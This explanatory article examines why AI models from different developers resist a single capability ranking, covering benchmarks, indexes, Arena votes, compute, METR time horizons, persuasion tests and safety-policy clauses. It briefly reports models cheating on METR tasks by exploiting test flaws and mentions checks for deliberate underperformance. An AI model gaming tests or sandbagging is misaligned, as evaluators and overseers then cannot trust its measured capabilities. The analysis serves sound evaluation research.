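# Ranking AI models from different developers by capability: why no measure is agreed, and what goes wrong when benchmark results set the order

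## What a capability ranking claims, and who needs one

A capability ranking lists AI models in order from least to most capable. When one developer (a company or group that trains models) releases several models, their order is usually clear because they are sold as smaller and larger models or as successive versions. Models from different developers have no agreed order. People who compile rankings use benchmark scores, indexes built from many benchmarks, ratings from human votes, or the amount of computation used in training, and these measures give somewhat different orders. Buyers still want a ranking to help them choose between products, researchers want one to study whether more capable models are also more honest or better at forecasting, and some developers need one because their safety policies depend on what their competitors have built.

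### Five models and an honesty test

In an invented study, a researcher writes an honesty test of 200 questions. In each question, the user presses for a false answer, and the model earns a point if it keeps to the answer it gave without pressure. She tests five models from three developers: a small and a large model from the same Alder release, an old Birch model and its successor, and Cedar's only model. She also looks up all five models' results on two existing 200-item tests, one of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. The figures are percentages.

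| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Small | 41 | 58 | 52 |
| Birch Old | 55 | 44 | 60 |
| Cedar | 62 | 30 | 79 |
| Alder Large | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| Birch New | 74 | 51 | 83 |

She would like to write that more capable models are more honest. To support that claim, she must rank the five models by capability and then relate that ranking to the honesty results. The second step gets most of the attention in a paper because it produces the finding, but any mistake in the ranking also affects the finding.

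Capability here means what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it properly. Nobody observes it directly, so it has to be inferred from test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is the number that rule gives a model. An index is a single number computed from many benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. A score or index becomes a capability measure when someone uses it to order models. The researcher's conclusion is a capability effect, a claim that some other property rises or falls as capability rises. Her capability measure should not overlap with the honesty test, or the argument becomes circular.

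As a measure of capability, percentage scores guarantee only an order. Each six-point gap on the mathematics test represents twelve more problems solved, but not necessarily the same gain in capability. Cedar, Alder Large and Birch New score 62, 68 and 74, but the extra problems that Birch New solves may be far harder than the ones that lift Alder Large above Cedar. A scale that shows only which of two things is greater is an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

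The claim that more capable models are more honest needs only an ordinal scale, but the claim that honesty rises by four points for every ten points of capability needs an interval scale. Comparing rates of improvement also needs an interval scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the developer Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 1.9 figure is meaningful only if a one-point difference represents the same amount of capability everywhere on that index.

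### Relating one order to another

For two orderings of the same models the usual summary is a rank correlation, and the commonest of these is Spearman's rho. It runs from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, when they are identical. The calculation replaces each score with a rank, takes the difference d between a model's two ranks, and squares it. With n models and no ties,

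ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Σd² is largest when one order exactly reverses the other. Its maximum is n(n² − 1)/3, which is 40 for five models. In effect, the formula divides Σd² by this maximum, doubles the result and subtracts it from 1. If models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they would occupy, and the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Here is the working for the mathematics test, with rank 1 for the lowest score.

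| Model | Mathematics rank | Honesty rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Small | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch Old | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedar | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Alder Large | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Birch New | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. That looks like strong support for the sentence, leaving aside whether five models are enough to rule out luck.

Now suppose she had ordered the models by programming. Cedar drops to the bottom and Alder Large goes to the top, the squared rank differences add up to 26, and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More capable models are now, if anything, slightly less honest, although the honesty results haven't changed. Both tests rank Alder Large above Alder Small and Birch New above Birch Old, as the developers themselves would. There are 30 ways to order the five models that keep those two rankings, and ρ ranges from −0.3 to +1 across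 them. Her finding therefore depends almost entirely on how she ranks one developer's models against another's.

### Why the order is easier inside one developer's range

Alder knows that its large model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than its small one, that it spent more computation on the large model, and that it built both by much the same process. Birch built its new model to replace the old one and had good reason to hold it back if it was worse. A recent small model can still outperform an older large one, and a successor can do worse than its predecessor on a particular task. But a developer has several clues about how its own models rank, and these mostly agree and can be checked against its own records.

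Anthropic has used such records to time its safety tests. An earlier version of its safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), calculates a similar quantity by multiplying the two factors, so three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold effective scale-up. This calculation requires knowing both factors.

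Outsiders usually don't know how large the leading commercial models are or how much computation they used. Under the same policy, external reviewers can read nearly unredacted risk reports, but even they must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A researcher who wants to compare Alder Large with Birch New by size or computation has to work from estimates.

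Developers also differ in what they train their models to do well. In the invented study, Alder may have put more effort into programming and Birch into mathematics, in which case the question of which is more capable has no answer until someone specifies the task. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* attributes the difficulty to the technology's generality, since one system can write code and imitate a Dutch painter, and may be excellent at the first and poor at the second. The article's examples are models from 2024 that have long since been replaced, but its point about generality still applies.

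Release habits also affect a public ranking, because it covers only the models that developers have chosen to release. The gap between those and the models they hold can be large. METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The choice of models therefore changes the result even for a single developer. The gap may widen, because Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a competitor keeps releasing models at its old pace, it will rise in the public rankings whether or not it has the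 stronger model internally.

### Who relies on rankings across developers

Buyers need the least from a ranking. A firm that wants a model for document analysis can ignore the general ranking and try three candidates on its own documents. Many buyers still start from published scores, and Communications of the ACM warns that developers grade their own models and report the results themselves. A model whose training data contained the test questions will also look better than it is.

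Researchers need more, because a claim about the effect of capability is a claim about models in general. A researcher running the honesty test could use only one developer's models, where the capability order is less likely to be wrong, but her conclusion would then cover only those models. To draw a conclusion about AI models in general, she has to include models from different developers and rank them against each other.

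Forecasters want to know how far apart the developers are, usually in months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that a gap of more than a few months between US companies is rare, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One way to compute such a lag is to take the follower's best score today and find when the leader first reached it. An ordinal scale is enough for this, since the calculation depends only on when one score matched another. It still requires a single measure for both developers, and the lag may be much longer or shorter on a programming benchmark than on a mathematics benchmark.

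### Safety rules that depend on relative position

A few safety practices also depend on comparing models, and some depend on comparing developers. These practices differ a good deal in how complete a ranking they require.

The least demanding capability comparison is the relative capability assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes it, drawing on member companies' practice. A developer compares a new model with already evaluated models to draw a conclusion about risk. It can argue that the new model is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. Or it can argue that the new model is about as strong as one that specific safeguards have made safe, and then apply similar safeguards. The Forum wants benchmarks that correlate with broader capabilities, still distinguish between the best models, and give stable results when a prompt is reworded.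 Its examples, all in common use at the time, include LAB-Bench for practical biology research, SWE-bench for software engineering and GPQA for graduate-level science questions. The Forum expects developers to replace these benchmarks as models improve. It also asks developers to prompt the models consistently and to check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

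The Forum names benchmarks, but its account of the method gives no formula for combining them to decide which model is ahead. The usual case does not need one. The Forum's example is a model that scores *consistently* lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe, and a model that is lower on every benchmark ranks lower under any weighting. In the invented study, Cedar scores below both Alder Large and Birch New on both capability tests, so it ranks behind them however the tests are weighted. Alder Large and Birch New each win one test, so their order depends on the weighting. The method therefore works well for models behind the frontier but fails at the top, where the question of which model leads arises. The Forum also cautions that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may call for separate assessment even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks.

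In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced a new version of its safety policy, stated that OpenAI may adjust its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, OpenAI would check carefully that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and satisfy itself that severe harm would not become meaningfully more likely overall. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal obligations in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

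This clause does not require OpenAI to know who is ahead, because even a competitor far behind it could trigger the clause with a dangerous enough system. OpenAI does have to establish that another developer's model is that dangerous, and the announcement names no test for this. OpenAI would have to judge a model that it did not train and whose safeguards it sees only from outside.

Anthropic's rule does depend on who is ahead. Before 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy also included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that approach because, it argued, a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from 24 February 2026,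 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The first scenario, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

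The policy names no benchmark or index for measuring this lead, and no number of months or points that would make it significant. A neighbouring provision calls for a "competitive landscape analysis" when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, but it doesn't specify a method either. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

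The commitment takes effect only when there is clear evidence about competitors, and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it is ahead. A disputed ranking, with each of two developers ahead on some tests, would hardly count as clear evidence, so the commitment would not bind. The harder it is to rank models across developers, the less often the commitment will apply. In later versions, however, Anthropic said that it may also pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

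Four revisions had followed by July 2026, and the wording of the clause is the same in version 3.4, but the definition of "highly capable" changed twice. In Anthropic's current text, a model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly largely because of automated research. A company could in principle judge both of these from the inside, but not the second condition of the lead clause, which concerns competitors.

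The first condition nearly became a practical question in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares this with a company document from the day before, in which Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. The filing did not identify the future models or give dates, so it is unclear whether a highly capable model is imminent in the clause's sense. When Zinner looked, Anthropic's policy page had no entry later than August, though UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the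 AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update.

If such a model is imminent, the comparison depends on models that competitors have not released or not yet trained. Amodei estimates that US companies are a few months apart, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. At the end of November, he used the same estimate to explain why he called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model "substantial".

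## Choosing a measure: compute, single benchmarks, human votes and task length

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each came first in at least one public ranking. Most of the figures come from two organisations. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines test results into its Intelligence Index and publishes separate tests, such as AA-3D for building interactive 3D scenes and AA-Robotics for planning and acting in the physical world. Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Arena scores below are from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table on a Chinese technology news site. The other scores are from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

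| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Arena votes, text | 1503 | outside the top ten | 1527 |
| Arena votes, web front ends | 1824 | 1766 | 1769 |
| AA-3D | 1271 | 1318 | no score given |
| AA-Robotics | 75 | 79 | no score given |

Gemini is third on the index but leads the human votes on text, where no OpenAI model made the top ten. Astra trails Fable by three points on the index but beats it at 3D scenes and robotics. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Astra and Fable are tied on another index, Epoch AI's ECI.

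The order can also change while the models stay the same. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it at 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice within a week. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Fable's lead first shrank to 57 against 55, and then both models scored 53 in version 4.3. OpenAI's own table put Fable ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, when the models could use tools. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead by 166 to 164 on the ECI, but Fable ahead by 167 to 164 when only software engineering benchmarks count.

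Measures sometimes agree. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes how, in early July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all eight of Artificial Analysis' specialised indices and Arena's text, code and agent rankings. On the main index, it led the best model from another developer by about five points, no larger than the lead that Fable 5.1 lost in September. The agreement between different kinds of measure was better evidence that Fable 5 was ahead than the size of its lead on any one of them.

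### Training compute, size and release date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no maximum, and a developer can't raise it by leaking test questions into the training data. Within one lineage (models from one developer that share a training pipeline), more compute usually produces a better model.

Training compute is a much weaker guide across developers, even where the figures are known, because better data, better algorithms and further training after the main run can all improve a model more than extra compute would. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the older GPT-4.5. A ranking by compute would therefore place GPT-5 below a model it replaced.

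Size has the same weakness and is also hard to define. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the capabilities of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two of them come from Alibaba's Qwen series. The older one has 235 billion parameters and the newer one, from the following half-year, has 27 billion. On the paper's scale, where higher is better, the newer model scores 1.13 in coding against −0.80 for the older one, and 1.22 against 0.98 in science. They are level in mathematics. But the older model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. It uses 22 billion at a time, which makes it the smaller of the two by that count.

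Observers sometimes try to infer the size of closed models. Artificial Analysis noticed that larger open-weight models get more questions right on its factual knowledge test. Fable 5's high accuracy on the test therefore hints that it is larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. This is a reasonable way to guess at size, but the estimate can't serve as an independent check on benchmark scores because it comes from one.

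Release date is at least public, and it ranks successive flagship models fairly well. It ranks other models badly, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside large ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, though their index scores differ by five points. A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its index of coding agents, mainly because the newer model left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Release date is the right variable for claims about change over time, but it is only a rough substitute for a measure of capability, because training methods, safety measures and product fashions also change with the date.

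### A single benchmark

A benchmark score is the right measure for claims about the kind of task in that benchmark, but problems arise when someone treats it as a measure of general capability.

Six models from five developers led at least one of the nine component tests when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 led three, including a coding test and the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra led both science tests, and four other models led one test each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had the best score (67%) on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models work in a terminal (a text window for typing commands). On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has models do scientific research tasks in a terminal, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi would therefore rank first on one terminal test and well down the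 order on the other.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

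The benchmark was not much use for ranking at its launch either. Five per cent of 50 problems is two or three, so a model could have overtaken the leader by solving a couple more. A benchmark ranks models well only when their scores are spread out between the lowest and highest possible scores, and the models in a study may vary too much for that. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the leading models' scores are well spread, but most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested score under 10%. An easier benchmark would separate those models, but the leaders would all score near the maximum.

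Index makers respond by changing the tests. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. It also cut CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, from 70 questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The smaller set restores the differences between the top models, but its scores can't be compared with scores from the full set, which is awkward for anyone whose panel includes older models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, all standard choices not long ago, among its legacy benchmarks.

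### Getting more out of a saturated benchmark

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, proposes a way to compare models whose benchmark scores have reached the ceiling. Two models that both solve a problem may solve it in quite different ways, and a transcript, the full record of a model's work on a task, preserves the difference. The paper examines whether transcripts of correct solutions alone are enough to tell which model is stronger.

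The researchers tested this on past models, sorted into half-year periods. For each period they took eight new models as targets and seven or eight from the preceding half-year as references. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. A language model acting as judge then read two correct transcripts for the same saturated task and predicted which came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers used comparisons between reference models to work out how the judge's choices related to known differences in capability, then used comparisons with each target to place it on the same scale.

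Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26 across the 16 target models, which date from late 2025 and early 2026. That was 5.3 times lower than the error of 1.37 from assigning every target the average capability of the reference models, which is about the best estimate possible from a saturated score. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length gave 0.86, but neither was reliably better than assigning the average. The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, though it also had the lowest error in science and mathematics.

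The method failed on a new type of model. The first reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, on a scale where all eight reference models lay within two units of each other. Hiding the reasoning from the judges removed only about half the error. This failure matters because people most need a new estimate when models have just changed.

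The method depends on reference capabilities that come from benchmark scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gets them from a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and model capability together, using the tasks that at least one of the three strongest reference models got wrong. So the method needs a harder, unsaturated set of tasks to calibrate the judge, at least for the previous generation of models. The difficulty estimates also used all the models' answers, including those from later models, which nobody would have had at the time. The method can extend an existing capability scale to new models for a while, but it can't create one, and the estimates inherit any narrowness in the harder tasks. Someone with a saturated benchmark and good reference values from elsewhere could reasonably use it for coding models, with a warning about new kinds of model.

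### Ratings from human votes

Human votes have no ceiling, because voters can always prefer one good answer to another. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

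The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place with 1527, and Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh with 1503, differ by 24 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.06, and 10^−0.06 is 0.871, so Gemini's chance of winning a contest between them is 1/1.871, or 53.4%.

Equal differences in rating always mean equal odds of winning, so the ratings form an interval scale of voter preference, but not necessarily of capability. The formula also assumes that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C 69% of the time. Real votes may not fit this pattern, particularly if A is better at code and C at poetry.

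Arena's voters ask their own questions and judge by their own standards, so their votes are a good measure of which assistant people like to use, but not of anything voters can't check, such as whether a long proof is correct. IT之家 similarly warns that the ratings in its table reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. On the text list, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 all score 1503. Ordinary conversation probably no longer shows Anthropic's progress, though it is also possible that Anthropic has made none over several releases. Fable 5.2 is first on the front-end list, where voters compare web pages that the models have built.

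Small changes in rating can move a model several places. Fifth and tenth place on the text list are five points apart, which gives the higher-rated model a 50.7% chance of beating the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 24th to 29th in a week by losing three points from the 1485 listed by IT之家. Deliberately moving a model that far would take few votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank.

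A developer can also gain places without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Arena let some developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating has a margin of ±10 points, and if that is the usual 95% interval, its standard error is about 5. The best of ten identical variants measured that precisely would score about eight points too high on average. That would lift the model in tenth place on the November text list to fifth.

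### Task length

METR's time horizon expresses capability as the length of the tasks that a model can do. Skilled people first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With β at 0.69, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with an eight-hour 50% horizon would complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time.

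A time horizon is easier to grasp than an index score, and its unit stays the same when the tasks change, so it suits questions about how much work a model can do unsupervised. But it leaves out most work that a program can't easily score, and it treats the time a task takes a human as a measure of difficulty, though some long tasks are merely tedious. It also depends on having enough long tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks in the set, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

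A model's time horizon also depends on how the evaluator scores cheating, which means earning points by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheated attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures is defensible because the work didn't get done. Leaving them out is also defensible, because the model might have succeeded honestly had it tried, and counting them as successes at least gives an upper bound. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings, for the same model and the same attempts. Anyone ranking GPT-5.6 Sol by time horizon has to choose one of these rules and apply it to every other model on the list.

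### Nine measures of one ability

The measures so far record different things, so some disagreement is expected. A stricter test compares measures that are all supposed to record the same thing. In October 2026, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie did this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, running nine published methods for measuring how persuasive a model is on the same fifteen models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Wherever a method needed a judge or someone to persuade, they used the same two older OpenAI models, so that differences between methods would not come from the audience.

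The table describes each method and gives the rank correlation between its results and a general capability score, which is the average of a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. The researchers ran both tests themselves because no public leaderboard covered all fifteen models.

| Method | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
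| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the other party to say a secret word unawares | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant party into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist asking for money | −0.04 |
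| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false statement | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | not calculated |

Mislead Debate gave unstable results, partly because of a tight length limit, so the main analysis uses the other eight methods. The mean rank correlation between pairs of those methods was 0.25, or 0.235 with all nine included. No pair had a correlation above 0.73, and seven different models came first on at least one method. Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another.

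Noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlations between methods. When the researchers split each method's items in half at random, the two halves gave the models similar enough scores to allow correlations of at least 0.86 between methods. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

Most of the agreement was about weak models. Among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines, the mean correlation was 0.35. Among the five they reached through developers' APIs (online interfaces to models on someone else's computers), which were also the most capable, it was 0.00. Five models are few, and models of similar strength are harder to order on any test, so the zero doesn't prove that the methods are unrelated for the most capable models. But anyone who used one method to pick the most persuasive leading model would have no support from the others.

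Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero persuasion, and Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some refusals were less obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely declined the False Claim task outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false statement instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. A low score on this test is therefore partly a sign of good behaviour, which is why capable models do worse on it.

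The type of task also seems to matter. The five methods based on open argument agreed with each other fairly well (0.56), while the three reliable methods based on manipulation barely agreed (0.03). With only eight methods to compare, this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the 18 groupings the researchers had tried. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the general capability ranking than to that of any other persuasion measure, so it may add little to an ordinary benchmark.

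The refusals create the same problem for a capability ranking as the cheating in METR's tests, because a score depends on how the model behaved during the test as well as on what it can do. Developers differ in what they train models to refuse, so a test that some models refuse will rank those models wrongly for reasons unrelated to capability. Tests that models rarely refuse are safer for ranking models, and a study should report any refusals separately.

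### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Policymakers often ask how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, since nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are public. The answer depends heavily on the measure. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, Artificial Analysis put the gap at 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were 26 points behind, on 32.

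Results vary even more between single benchmarks. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so there was no gap on that test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the leader scored 63%, Kimi 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. Arena's voters saw little difference between the models. In IT之家's November table, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were tied at 1482, though they were 14 points apart on the index. The top model led them by 45 points, which corresponds to winning 56% of contests against either.

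The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that the best US model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. That result is more than a year old and covers only one Chinese developer, but it is consistent with newer figures, in which the gap is wider on difficult technical work than in conversation.

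None of these gaps is measured in months, and converting them requires the leader's past scores on the same version of the same test. Epoch AI did this with the ECI in October 2025 and found that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Amodei put the US lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, but this isn't directly comparable with Epoch's figure because it is an upper limit rather than an average, and it compares countries. Epoch's open-weight group includes American models, and some of the Chinese models in Amodei's comparison are closed.

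## Combining many benchmarks into one index

With an index, users don't have to pick one benchmark, but someone still has to decide how much each benchmark counts. Suppose model A scores 90 and 40 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 80 and 52. With equal weights, B leads 66 to 65. If the first benchmark counts for 60% and the second for 40%, A leads 70 to 68.8. A scores 10 points higher on the first benchmark and 12 points lower on the second, so it leads whenever the first benchmark's weight is above 12/22, or about 55%.

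In the invented honesty study, the correlation between capability and honesty was 0.9 when the models were ranked by mathematics and −0.3 when they were ranked by programming. A plain average of the two tests puts Alder Large first on 67, followed by Birch New on 62.5, Alder Small and Birch Old tied on 49.5, and Cedar last on 46. With this average, the correlation is 0.15. The average measures ability at an equal mixture of mathematics and programming, and other mixtures give other results. Using both tests doesn't in itself make the average more correct than either one. The researcher therefore has to fix her weights before she looks at the honesty scores, or she could pick the weights that produce the finding she wants.

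Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If models score between 20 and 80 on one benchmark and between 84 and 90 on another, the first almost entirely determines the order of the averages. An index maker can correct for this by dividing each benchmark's scores by their spread. But then a model's index score depends on which other models are included, and a nearly saturated benchmark, whose remaining differences may be mostly noise, gets as much influence as a good one.

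Rankings of real models also change with the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions in 54 existing benchmarks by subject and skill, then compared 15 open-weight models on different parts of the collection. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in a different order on the science questions than on the art and sports questions. The researchers also drew 1,000-question English tests in four different mixes, 100 times each. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points between mixes, enough to swap models with similar scores but not to put a weak model first. Such a swap can still matter to a buyer. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B replaced the larger Qwen3-Next-80B in first place.

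### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by judgement. Version 5.0.1 uses nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. These scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

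Version 4.3 weighted the agents and general categories at 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning at 20% each. Under those weights, with knowledge work substituted for the old agents category, Mistral Large 4 would total 28.1. This is only an illustration, because the categories did not contain the same tests, but it shows that changing the weights can move a total by two points without any change in the underlying scores. Two points was the gap between second and third place in November.

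One of the nine components, AA-Briefcase, gives each model a rating instead of a percentage, based on comparisons with other models. Such ratings change when new models are added to the comparison. Raschka explains that Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in a model's official total, even though the published rating can change later.

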